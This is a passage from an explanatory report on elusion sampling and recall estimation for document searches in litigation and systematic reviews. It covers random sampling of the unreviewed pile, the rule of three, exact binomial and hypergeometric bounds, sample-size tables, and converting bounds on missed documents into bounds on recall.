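# Elusion sampling and recall estimation: bounding how many relevant documents a search missed

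## Recall, elusion and the documents a search does not return

Reading every document in a large collection costs too much, so people search it and leave unread the documents that the search does not return. Elusion sampling and recall estimation are statistical methods for estimating how many of those unread documents are relevant. The simplest method is to read a random sample of them. Other methods compare the results of two separate searches, or add known documents to the collection beforehand and check whether the search returns them.

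Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search has found. Searchers can count the relevant documents they have found, which gives the numerator. But nobody knows the denominator, the total number of relevant documents, until someone has read every document, as Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*.

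### Where the problem arose

Much of the work on missed documents comes from law and medicine. In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other properly requests, a process called discovery. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that the party holding the files must make a reasonable effort to find everything that answers the request, and that a court can punish it for producing too little. The other side can't easily tell if documents are missing because it has no access to the files.

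When a case involves hundreds of thousands of emails, lawyers increasingly use software to rank the documents by likely relevance, then read from the top. This is usually called technology-assisted review, but Grossman and Cormack (2013), in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, list several other names, including "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review", and complain about the confusion.

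A systematic review in medicine tries to gather every study on a question and draw one answer from them. Reviewers search several databases, and typically two people read each title and abstract. High recall matters because studies that are hard to find tend to differ from those that are easy to find. For example, a trial with a disappointing result may never reach a journal. An incomplete search can therefore bias the answer as well as make it less precise, so Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for such reviews, asks for searches "as extensive as possible".

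The best-known measurement of the gap between believed and actual recall is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It studied a corporate lawsuit in which the defence could search just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, by keyword on an IBM system. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals ran the searches. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the documents the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge them without telling them where the documents came from. Over the 40 requests for which they calculated results, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

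Even 20% is a high estimate of recall. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of everything unread would have had to be unmanageably large. Blair and Maron therefore sampled only the parts of the unread material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. Their count left out any relevant documents in the rest of the unread material, so they treat each recall figure as a maximum.

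Blair and Maron suspected that the experienced lawyers were so wrong about their own case because people take a mostly relevant set of results for a complete one. The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches returned, and on average 79% of those were relevant. To test this explanation, Blair and Maron looked at the requests where the first results had satisfied the lawyer. A somewhat higher share of those results was relevant, 85.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

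The finding itself has held up better. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, write that nobody had contradicted it in 35 years. They cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. They also report that keyword searches in the TREC Legal Track, an evaluation of legal search methods run under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, averaged 57% recall in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. The 2006 figure is well above Blair and Maron's, which suggests that recall is not always near 20%, but it is still below 75%. Software that ranks documents can do much better. Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark on one such method, report that two methods did so at TREC but most others did not. A lawyer using any of these methods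 still has to check whether a particular search achieved high recall.

### Four numbers from one table

The corpus is the fixed, listed set of documents about which the searcher wants to make a claim. A relevant document is one that meets a stated criterion, for example that it mentions a certain contract, or that it says X. The search divides the corpus in two. The retrieved set contains the documents that the search returned for reading, and the discard pile contains those that it did not return and that nobody has read. (Lawyers call the discard pile the null set, and they often write "responsive" where a librarian would write "relevant".)

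One example will do for everything that follows. A corpus holds 50,000 documents. A search returns 1,000 of them, somebody reads all 1,000, and 90 turn out to be relevant. The other 49,000 lie in the discard pile. Crossing the two divisions, retrieved or not and relevant or not, gives the table that Oard and Webber use to define their measures:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
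| Retrieved set | true positives, TP = 90 | false positives, FP = 910 | 1,000 |
| Discard pile | false negatives, FN = ? | true negatives, TN = ? | 49,000 |
| Corpus | TP + FN = ? | FP + TN = ? | 50,000 |

Four ratios come out of it.

- Prevalence is the share of the whole corpus that is relevant: (TP + FN) / 50,000.
- Precision is the share of the retrieved set that is relevant: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found: TP / (TP + FN).
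- Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is relevant: FN / (FN + TN).

In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) suggest thinking of elusion as precision in the unreviewed documents, although elusion should be low rather than high.

In the example, precision is 90 / 1,000, or 9%. The other three ratios all contain FN, the number of relevant documents the search missed, which can't be calculated from the reading done so far. One person could find FN by reading the whole pile, but at the 20 to 25 documents an hour that Oard and Webber report for reviewers at TREC, that would take about 2,000 to 2,450 hours.

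Medical writers call recall "sensitivity", so Cochrane's instruction to maximise sensitivity while keeping reasonable precision puts recall first. Oard and Webber's survey mistakenly swaps the formulas for sensitivity and specificity.

### Low elusion with low recall

Recall can be low even when elusion is low, because the pile can be large. If elusion in the example is 1%, the 49,000 documents in the pile include 490 relevant ones. The corpus then contains 90 + 490 = 580 relevant documents, and recall is 90 / 580, or about 16%.

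The mismatch arises because the two ratios have different denominators. Elusion is the number of relevant documents missed divided by the size of the whole pile, which is huge and mostly irrelevant, whereas recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the total number of relevant documents, which is small. For recall to reach 90% in this corpus, the pile could hold only ten relevant documents, an elusion of about 0.02%.

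Grossman and Cormack consider a corpus in which 1% of the documents are relevant and a review that labels every document irrelevant. The review finds nothing, yet its elusion is 1%, a figure that they say people commonly offer as evidence of a good review. When a search returns nothing, the discard pile is the whole corpus, so elusion equals prevalence. In the running example, 580 relevant documents give a prevalence of 1.16%, which would also be the elusion of a search that returned nothing. Elusion barely reflects how much better the actual search did. It falls only to 1.00% after 1,000 documents have been read, although the search found 90 relevant documents and 1,000 picked at random would have contained about 12.

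Elusion can also change when the search has not. Oard and Webber observe that it depends on how selective people were when they assembled the corpus. If somebody adds 50,000 canteen menus to the example and the search correctly returns none of them, the number of unreturned documents grows to 99,000 and elusion falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The search still misses the same 490 relevant documents, and recall is still 16%.

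People use elusion mostly because it is easy to estimate. They draw a random sample from the pile, read it, and work out what share is relevant. They can't sample for recall as directly, because nobody has a list of the relevant documents to draw from. Elusion becomes informative when multiplied by the size of the pile, which gives a number of missed documents to compare with the number found. Grossman and Cormack add that the same standard of relevance must apply to both numbers. If a strict reader judges the pile and a lenient one judged the retrieved set, the search will look better than it was.

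In litigation, parties usually argue about the documents that the elusion percentage represents. Favro wrote *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* as special master, a court-appointed neutral, in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. A January 2023 order gave him the power to decide which further relevant documents, if any, Deal Genius should produce from the null set after it finished its elusion test.

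### A search that finds nothing

In a second version of the example, a search of the same corpus again returns 1,000 documents and somebody reads them all, but the criterion is now "says X" and none of them meets it. The searcher would like to conclude that no document in the corpus says X, which is called an absence claim here.

TP is now zero, so recall is no longer useful. If any document in the pile says X, recall is 0 / FN, which is zero whether the search missed one document or a thousand. If no document says X, recall is 0 / 0, which is undefined. The quantity to use is FN itself, because the absence claim is true only if FN is zero.

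An absence claim has to meet a much stricter standard than the one set by the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who could accept missing a quarter of the relevant documents. A single missed document makes the claim false, and one document in a pile of 49,000 is an elusion of about 0.002%. At an elusion of 1%, 490 documents in the pile would say X, yet a searcher who had read 1,000 documents without finding one that did might feel quite sure that there were none.

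### What a 95% upper bound means

An estimate from a sample depends partly on which documents happen to be drawn. Two people who each draw 500 documents from the same pile may well find different numbers of relevant ones, so a careful report gives a bound or an interval along with the estimate.

A 95% upper bound on elusion is computed from the sample by a rule whose result falls below the true elusion in at most 5% of repeated samples. Exact formulas exist for this. Oard and Webber, and Lewis and colleagues, also define confidence intervals by what would happen over many samples. Suppose the pile holds 490 relevant documents, and a thousand people each take their own random sample and compute their own bound. On average, at most 50 of them will get a figure below 490, and they will not be able to tell from their own samples that it is too low.

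So the 95% describes how often the rule works, not the probability that this particular pile has an elusion below the bound. The pile's elusion is fixed, and assigning a probability to it would require some prior opinion about how many relevant documents such piles tend to contain, which the usual calculation doesn't use. Grossman and Cormack call an interval of this kind strong evidence "but never proof", and describe the choice of 95% as a widespread and somewhat arbitrary convention.

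An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true value, because it can be far too high. Grossman and Cormack give the example of asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis today. Very likely, all of them would answer no. The 95% interval would then run from zero to 0.15% of the population, or 57,000 people. The actual number of diagnoses is about 617 a day, which is below the upper bound, as it should be, but the bound is more than 90 times larger.

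The bound accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every document the search did not return had the same chance of entering the sample, and that the person or model reading the sample recognised each relevant document in it. It does not cover documents that never entered the corpus.

Suppose a sample from the example's pile gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on elusion. At 95% confidence, the pile then holds at most 490 relevant documents. In the first form of the example, this means recall is at least about 16% and could be as high as 100%. In the second form, the searcher who found no document that says X can conclude only that between 0 and 490 of the unread documents say it.

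## Sampling the discard pile and bounding what it holds

An elusion test uses a random sample of the discard pile to calculate an upper bound on elusion. The calculation takes a minute in a spreadsheet. People are more likely to make mistakes earlier, when they define the pile, draw the sample and read the documents.

### Running an elusion test

The steps below are general. Any product-specific details come from Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the instructions for running elusion tests in its document-review platform.

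1. Freeze the search. Write down the query, the ranking model and the cutoff, and change none of them until the test is over. On Relativity's platform, starting the test closes the other review queues and stops the ranking model from updating.
2. List the discard pile. In Relativity's version this means every document that ranks below the cutoff and has no decision recorded against it, including any that a reviewer skipped or marked as neutral. A document that is not on the list can't enter the sample, so the bound won't cover it.
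3. Choose a sample size and draw that many documents at random, so that every document on the list has the same chance. Taking the 300 oldest documents, or 300 that look promising, breaks the calculation.
4. Have somebody read the sample without knowing which documents came from the pile. One way is to shuffle them in with documents that the search did return.
5. Count the relevant ones, using a rule fixed in advance for documents that the reader can't open or can't decide on. Relativity counts skipped and neutral documents as relevant, which can only raise the result. Dropping them would assume that difficult documents are no more likely to be relevant than easy ones.
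6. Compute the upper bound on elusion from the sample size and the count, then multiply it by the number of documents in the pile.

The fourth step, blind reading, is easy to neglect. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A panel of 13 experts put blinders on him and found that he answered correctly only when the questioner already knew the answer. A reviewer who knows that the software has rejected every document in the stack has a similar hint. If reviewers know or can guess the earlier decisions, Grossman and Cormack write, "we can place no bound on the error". Blind reading removes the hint, but the reader will still miss some relevant documents. A later section deals with those mistakes. Until then, this report assumes that the reader correctly labels every sampled document as relevant or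 not relevant.

### Why labels from the retrieved set are not enough

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no calculation from the retrieved set can put a useful bound on what a search missed, unless it adds assumptions about the unread documents. Blair and Maron suspected that their lawyers had judged their searches from the retrieved documents alone, which is tempting because people who run a search have usually read what it returned.

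Suppose that a method reports an upper bound on the number of relevant documents in the pile, and that this bound is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true labels are. In the running example, the method uses the labels of the 1,000 retrieved documents. It may also use the text of all 50,000 documents and their search engine scores, but no labels from the pile.

Two versions of the corpus could have the same documents and the same labels in the retrieved set, but in one version nothing in the pile is relevant, and in the other all 49,000 documents are. The method receives the same information in both versions, so it has to report the same bound. To be correct 95% of the time when the whole pile is relevant, it has to report 49,000 at least 95% of the time. It will then report 49,000 just as often when nothing in the pile is relevant, and that bound is uninformative because the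 pile contains only 49,000 documents.

The proof applies only to methods that have to work for every possible set of labels, including the one nobody believes, in which all 49,000 unread documents are relevant. A searcher can get a much smaller number by assuming, for example, that relevant documents become steadily rarer further down the ranking. But the number is then only as good as the assumption, and the searcher can't test that assumption using labels from the retrieved set, because it is about documents outside the set. Randomly sampling the discard pile avoids the need for such an assumption.

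Sampling the whole corpus would also work, but some of the labels would go to documents the search had already returned. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, the discard pile is 70% of the corpus, and finding no relevant documents in a sample of 300 from the pile is as informative as finding none in a sample of about 431 from the whole corpus. In the running example the pile is 98% of the corpus, so sampling only the pile reduces the number of labels needed by only about 2%.

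### Fixing the search before anyone sees the audit labels

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the test an audit. All of their guarantees depend on the searcher fixing the search, and the rule for auditing it, before looking at any label from the audit sample.

Suppose a sample of 300 documents from the discard pile contains two relevant ones, both with the phrase "side letter". The searcher adds the phrase to the query, and the search now returns both. The other 298 sampled documents are irrelevant, so the searcher presents them as a sample from the new discard pile with no relevant documents, which gives an upper bound on elusion of about 1%.

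The mistake is easier to see if the searcher adds the file numbers of those two documents to the search instead of the phrase. The new search then finds exactly two more relevant documents, yet the claimed bound falls from about 1,020 missed documents to about 490. Adding the phrase may well find more relevant documents than that, but the old sample can't show how many, because the searcher used it to choose the phrase.

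Searchers can use the old labels to improve the search, then draw a fresh sample to test the improved version. In Relativity's platform, if a team rejects the test result and resumes the project, the documents the team has just read are added to the ranking model's training data. The next test needs a new random sample from the new discard pile. Even learning only that a search failed its audit counts as seeing the labels, because the failure gives some information about where the relevant documents are.

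Repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a bad search, even when each test uses a fresh sample. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a search that misses more than the target allows. A team that tests ten such searches on separate samples, and stops when one passes, has up to a 40% chance of accepting a bad one. One remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned tests. With ten tests, each gets 0.5%, and the number of clean documents needed to bound elusion at 1% rises from 299 to 528 for each search.

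The team can sometimes avoid this. Suppose it has set a limit on how much a search may miss and prepared a series of searches, each returning only part of what the one before it returned. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have the team test the broadest search first, move to narrower ones until one fails, and keep the last one that passed. Narrowing a search never reduces what it misses, so the team can end up with a search that misses too much only if the broadest such search passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%.

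The plan also has to include the sample size. A team that finds one relevant document in 300 might want to draw another 300, hoping to lower the estimated rate. The usual formulas assume that the sample size didn't depend on what the reader found, so a team that wants the option to extend its sample has to start with a method designed for that.

### The rule of three

If elusion, the share of the discard pile that is relevant, is p, a randomly drawn document is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all irrelevant with probability (1 − p)^n. At 5% elusion, the chance that 59 draws are all irrelevant is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if elusion is 5% or more, a sample of 59 will contain no relevant documents less than one time in twenty.

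The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a simpler version:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n, the rule of three. This bound applies only when the sample contains no relevant documents. If the true elusion is above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples of that size will contain none.

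In the running example, somebody reads 300 documents from the pile and finds nothing relevant. The rule of three gives 3/300, or 1%, which is 490 of the 49,000 documents. The exact formula gives 0.994%, or about 487. The rule's bound is always slightly too high, which errs on the safe side, and the difference matters only in small samples. With ten clean documents, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 25.9%. Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* as a more accurate version that is still simple enough to use from memory. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 300 clean documents would bound elusion at about 1.5%.

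Doctors needed this before lawyers did, because they often have to judge the safety of a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is too, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Louis published a short note on the problem in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to a medical audience in 1983 with "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?".

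*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example about contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has been used on 167 patients with no reactions. The rule of three bounds its risk at 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the result is very weak evidence about which agent is safer.

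Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommend the rule when a surgical team reports no complications in more than 30 patients.

In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) trace the rule to an exact limit that Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934, and show that none of the other popular non-Bayesian methods leads to it. They also explain that the 3 is a bound on the average number of events in samples of the same size, and that any one sample can contain more than the average. Some writers had made the common mistake of taking the rule to mean that a second sample of that size would contain at most three events.

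A coin-tossing argument shows how far off this reading is. Suppose that two samples of 300 contain four relevant documents between them. Each document was equally likely to land in either sample, so the chance that all four landed in the second is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. That is more than 5%, so three is too low to be a 95% limit on the second count. With five documents the chance falls to 1 in 32, about 3%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for predicting a second count. If one party to a lawsuit reports no relevant documents in a sample of 300 and the other party draws its own 300, finding four relevant ones would not by itself show that the first party had cheated.

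### Should prior knowledge lower the bound?

The rule of three uses only the sample, and Winkler and colleagues think this is a mistake. In the contrast-agent example, they suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to carry about the same risk as the old one, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After combining that opinion with the 167 clean patients by Bayes' rule, the doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with the 1.8% given by the rule of three.

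They also object to using the bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three bounds the test's false-positive rate at 3/13,000, which gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance, so using the bound made a dangerous condition look less likely.

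The second objection applies to document searches as much as to medicine. The first is harder to act on, because the relevant prior opinion would be about how good the search was, which is what the elusion test is supposed to measure. In a lawsuit, the side asking for documents has no reason to accept the other side's confidence in its own search. There is also no neutral prior to use instead. Winkler and colleagues compare priors that statisticians commonly use to represent having no information, and find that with ten clean observations the resulting 95% limit ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%. When people disagree about how good the search was, a bound that uses only the sample is easier to defend, even though it is often much too high.

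### Samples that contain relevant documents

The rule of three works only for clean samples. When a sample of n contains k relevant documents, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the highest elusion at which a sample would still contain k or fewer relevant documents at least 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer relevant documents in n draws) = 0.05

where the left side adds up the binomial probabilities for 0, 1, and so on up to k. With k = 0 there is only one term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation is the one from the rule of three. For other values of k there is no equally simple formula, but in Excel the answer is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

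For a sample of 300 from the running example's pile, the results are:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated number in the pile | Upper bound on elusion | Upper bound on the number in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% | 487 |
| 1 | 163 | 1.57% | 770 |
| 2 | 327 | 2.08% | 1,021 |
| 3 | 490 | 2.56% | 1,256 |

Finding one relevant document in the sample raises the bound by more than half, so if a clean sample only just meets the target, a sample with one relevant document will miss it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show this for a corpus of 100,000 sentences with a discard pile of 70,000, using a stricter 97.5% bound. A clean sample of 300 gives an upper bound of 853 relevant sentences in the pile, which meets a target of at most 1% of the corpus, or 1,000 sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample raises the bound to 1,287, which is over the target.

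Clopper-Pearson bounds are called exact because they are too low in at most 5% of repeated samples, whatever the true elusion is. They are often too low less than 5% of the time, so they can be somewhat higher than necessary. Approximate intervals avoid some of that excess but lose the guarantee. For 300 clean documents, the popular Wilson interval gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.89%. If elusion were just above that, the limit would be too low about 6.8% of the time, because that is how often a sample of 300 would be clean.

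The binomial formula assumes that every draw comes from the full pile, as if the reader put each document back before taking the next. In a real sample, documents aren't put back, so each time the reader removes an irrelevant one, the relevant ones make up a slightly larger share of what remains. A sample with no relevant documents is therefore a little less likely than the formula implies, and slightly stronger evidence that the pile holds few of them.

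The hypergeometric distribution takes this into account. If the pile has N₀ documents and m of them are relevant, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b documents from a. The upper bound is the largest m for which this chance is still at least 5%. With 300 clean documents from 49,000, the chance is 5.01% for m = 485 and 4.98% for m = 486, so the bound is 485.

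A difference of two documents hardly matters, but the difference grows when the sample is a large part of the pile. If somebody reads half of the 49,000 documents and finds nothing relevant, the binomial upper bound is about six relevant documents and the hypergeometric bound is four. If somebody reads the entire pile and finds nothing, the binomial bound is still about three, although there is nothing left to find, while the hypergeometric bound is zero. If the sample contains k relevant documents, the method is the same, except that the formula adds up the chances of finding 0 to k.

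### Choosing the sample size

The exact formula can also be used to find how many clean documents a target requires. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give these sizes for 95% confidence. The last column, added here, applies each bound to the running example.

| Target for elusion | Clean documents needed for one search | Clean documents needed per search when ten searches share the 5% | Relevant documents the pile of 49,000 could still hold |
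|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 2,450 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 | 980 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 490 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 | 245 |

The size of the pile doesn't affect the first three columns. A sample of 299 documents with no relevant ones is enough to bound elusion at 1% whether the pile holds 49,000 documents or 4.9 million, but 1% of the larger pile is 49,000 documents. Anyone who needs to limit the number of missed documents has to start from a count rather than a percentage.

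These sizes are also minimums, because they assume that the sample will be clean. If the true elusion is 0.5%, the search meets a 1% target, but a sample of 299 will be clean only about 22% of the time, so the test would usually fail the search anyway. A planner who expects to find some relevant documents needs a larger sample, which can contain a few and still pass.

People often choose the sample size in a less useful way. Review software commonly asks for a confidence level and a "margin of error", and users enter 95% and 5%. The software then calculates how many documents are needed to estimate a share to within five percentage points if half of the documents are relevant. For a very large pile, it gives 385, while a 2% margin requires about 2,400. Grossman and Cormack would rather people just said "a random sample of size 385", because quoting the margin makes the sample sound more precise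 than it is. Many readers will also mistake the 5% for the margin on recall, which is several times larger.

In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, Lilith Bat-Leah shows how this default affects an elusion test. In her example, the discard pile has 100,000 documents, and a 95% confidence level with a 5% margin of error produces a sample of 383. Reviewers find five relevant documents, or 1.3%. A proper two-sided interval runs from about 0.4% to 3%, which corresponds to roughly 400 to 3,000 relevant documents in the pile. Adding and subtracting five percentage points would instead give a range from below zero, which is impossible, to 6.3%, about twice the proper upper limit. Relativity's instructions nonetheless describe the reported elusion rate as a range calculated by applying the margin of error to the sample rate.

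The more serious problem is that nobody chose the sample size of 383 by considering how many missed documents would be acceptable. Missing up to 3,000 documents may be tolerable if the review has found 30,000, but much less so if it has found 4,000. The same settings give the same sample size in both cases.

Bat-Leah recommends working backwards instead. In the case with 4,000 documents found, she decides that the review can miss at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the pile. She guesses that the true elusion is about 0.65% and looks for the smallest sample whose upper limit would fall below 1.33% if she is right. The answer is 1,078 documents, of which at most seven can be relevant. She uses the Wilson interval, which at this size gives almost the same result as Clopper-Pearson. If the true elusion is higher than she guessed, the test will probably fail, but the upper limit is still valid.

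### Ruling out a given number of missed documents

Suppose that somebody wants to show that the pile contains fewer than m relevant documents, where m might be 100, 10 or 1. If it does contain m, a random sample of n documents misses any one of them with probability 1 − n/N₀, and misses all m with a probability of at most (1 − n/N₀)^m. Setting this to 5% gives a sample size that is always large enough:

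n = N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

In the running example, ruling out 100 misses takes a clean sample of about 1,450 documents, and ruling out 10 takes about 12,700. Ruling out even a single miss takes 46,550, which is 95% of the pile.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can reduce these large numbers much if it has to work for every possible set of labels. Any valid audit has to read on the order of N₀/m documents from the pile. This holds even if the auditor can read the whole retrieved set, make random choices, and use everything read so far to choose the next document, such as the one that looks most likely to be relevant.

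Under the theorem, an audit must meet two conditions. If the pile contains m or more relevant documents, the audit may report fewer than m at most 5% of the time. If the pile contains none, the audit should usually report fewer than m. Without the second condition, an audit could satisfy the first without reading any documents, simply by never reporting fewer than m.

The proof is a thought experiment that compares two runs of the audit with the same random choices. In the first run, the pile has no relevant documents, and we suppose that the audit reads T documents and reports fewer than m misses. In the second, we imagine that m documents picked at random from the pile are relevant. (The proof adds no documents to the corpus, unlike the planted-document tests covered in a later section.) Until the audit reaches one of these m documents, it has the same information as in the first run, so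 it proceeds the same way. If it never reaches one, it stops at the same point and again reports fewer than m misses, which is now wrong.

So the audit can only avoid the error by reading one of the changed documents. Each document that it reads has a chance of m/N₀ of being one of them, so the chance of reading at least one is at most T × m/N₀. If an audit reads too little, it will usually miss them all and will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Write β for the chance that the audit fails to clear a pile that really is clean. Then the average number of documents it reads from a clean pile has to be at least

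(1 − β − 0.05) × N₀/m

A discard pile with no relevant documents always passes a random-sample test, so β should be zero for a fair comparison. The middle column below shows this minimum for the running example, and the last column shows what a simple random sample requires.

| Number of misses to rule out | Least that any valid audit must read on average | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 466 | 1,447 |
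| 10 | 4,655 | 12,685 |
| 1 | 46,550 | 46,550 |

For 100 or 10 misses, the columns differ by a factor of about three, so the theorem doesn't rule out a design that needs less reading. For a single miss, the columns are equal, so no design that always clears a clean pile can beat plain random sampling. Accepting a less reliable audit doesn't help much, since one that clears a clean pile only half the time still requires reading an average of 22,050 documents to rule out a single miss.

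A bound guaranteed for every possible set of labels can be loose, as dividing the pile into parts shows. Suppose that 9,000 documents in the running example rank just below the cutoff and the other 40,000 rank much lower. The searcher thinks any missed documents are probably near the cutoff, and so takes 150 documents from each part. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a valid way to do this, which bounds each part separately, splits the 5% between them and adds the results. If both samples are clean, the bound on the whole pile is about 1,190 relevant documents, compared with 485 from a single clean sample of 300 from the undivided pile. The searcher's belief may be correct, but the calculation doesn't use it, and only 150 of the 40,000 low-ranking documents are read, half as many as were read for the whole pile before.

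Oard and Webber report that reviewers read 20 to 25 documents an hour. At that rate, ruling out 100 misses would take about 58 to 72 hours, and ruling out 10 would take about 507 to 634. Claiming that nothing was missed requires the sample in the last row of the table, which would take about 1,860 to 2,330 hours to read. Only 2,450 documents would then remain, and reading those too would take another 98 to 123 hours and make sampling unnecessary.

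## From a bound on missed documents to a bound on recall

An elusion test bounds only the number of relevant documents the search missed. To bound recall, the searcher also needs to know how many relevant documents the search found, or how many the corpus holds in total. In the running example, the search found 90 relevant documents, so a bound of 485 missed documents is much less reassuring than it would be if the search had found 50,000.

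### When somebody has read the whole retrieved set

If somebody has read every retrieved document, the number found is an exact count and only the number missed is uncertain. More misses mean lower recall, so putting the upper bound on misses into the recall formula gives a lower bound on recall:

recall ≥ found / (found + upper bound on missed)

In the running example, 300 clean documents from the pile give an exact upper bound of 485 misses. Recall is therefore at least 90 / (90 + 485), or about 16%, at 95% confidence. If 900 of the 1,000 retrieved documents had been relevant instead of 90, the same sample would have given a lower bound on recall of about 65%.

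Certifying 90% recall is much more expensive. With 90 documents found, the search can have missed at most ten, so the test has to rule out eleven. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, that takes a clean sample of about 11,700 documents, nearly a quarter of the pile. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Recall to certify | Most misses allowed | Clean documents needed (approximate) |
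|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 1,590 |
| 75% | 30 | 4,510 |
| 90% | 10 | 11,700 |
| 95% | 4 | 22,100 |
| 99% | 0 | 46,550 |

In the last row, a single miss would reduce recall to 90/91, or 98.9%, so certifying 99% recall for this search means certifying that it missed nothing.

As the previous section showed, good searches often fail tests that require a clean sample. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) works out how often this happens in general. It considers a test of this kind that has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with recall below 70%. The test is more likely to reject a search than accept it unless the true recall is above 94%. By Dimm's formula, a search with 80% recall would pass only about 9% of the time.

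### When 0.5% of the corpus is half of what matters

Some audits express the bound on misses as a share of the whole corpus, which can make a poor search look good. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a corpus in which 1% of the documents are relevant and an audit bounds the misses at 0.5% of the corpus. If the corpus has 100,000 documents, 1,000 are relevant and the search may have missed 500 of them, so recall may be as low as 50%.

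The general conversion is

recall ≥ 1 − u/a

where u is the upper bound on the number missed and a is a lower bound on the total number of relevant documents. The value of a might come from a known total, a separate sample of the whole corpus, or knowledge of the subject. If it comes from a sample, it can be wrong too, so it needs its own share of the 5% risk of error.

This formula is less useful than the first one when somebody has read the retrieved set. In the running example, the searcher knows for certain only that the total is at least 90. The formula then gives 1 − 485/90, which is negative, whereas the first formula gave 16%.

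### Sampling both the retrieved set and the pile

Sometimes nobody reads everything that a search returns, for example when software returns 30,000 documents and a lawyer intends to hand them all over. The number found is then uncertain as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari deal with this by drawing separate random samples from the retrieved set and the discard pile, which they call a two-pool design. The sample from the retrieved set gives a lower bound, L, on the number of relevant documents found. The sample from the pile gives an upper bound, U, on the number missed. Then

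recall ≥ L / (L + U)

Either bound could be wrong, so the two have to share the 5% risk of error, for example with 2.5% each.

The worked example uses the corpus of 100,000 sentences from the previous section, of which the search returns 30,000. A sample of 500 from the retrieved set contains 100 relevant sentences. The best estimate of the number of relevant sentences found is 6,000, but the exact lower bound is 4,983. A sample of 300 from the unretrieved sentences contains no relevant ones, which again gives an upper bound of 853 misses. So recall is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or about 85.4%.

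If the pile sample had contained one relevant sentence, the upper bound on misses would have been 1,287 and the certified recall 79%. With two, the certified recall would have been about 75%.

The two error shares can differ, as long as the searcher fixes them before seeing the labels. Allowing 4% for the pile and 1% for the retrieved set would raise the result in this example to about 86.5%.

### Estimating recall directly

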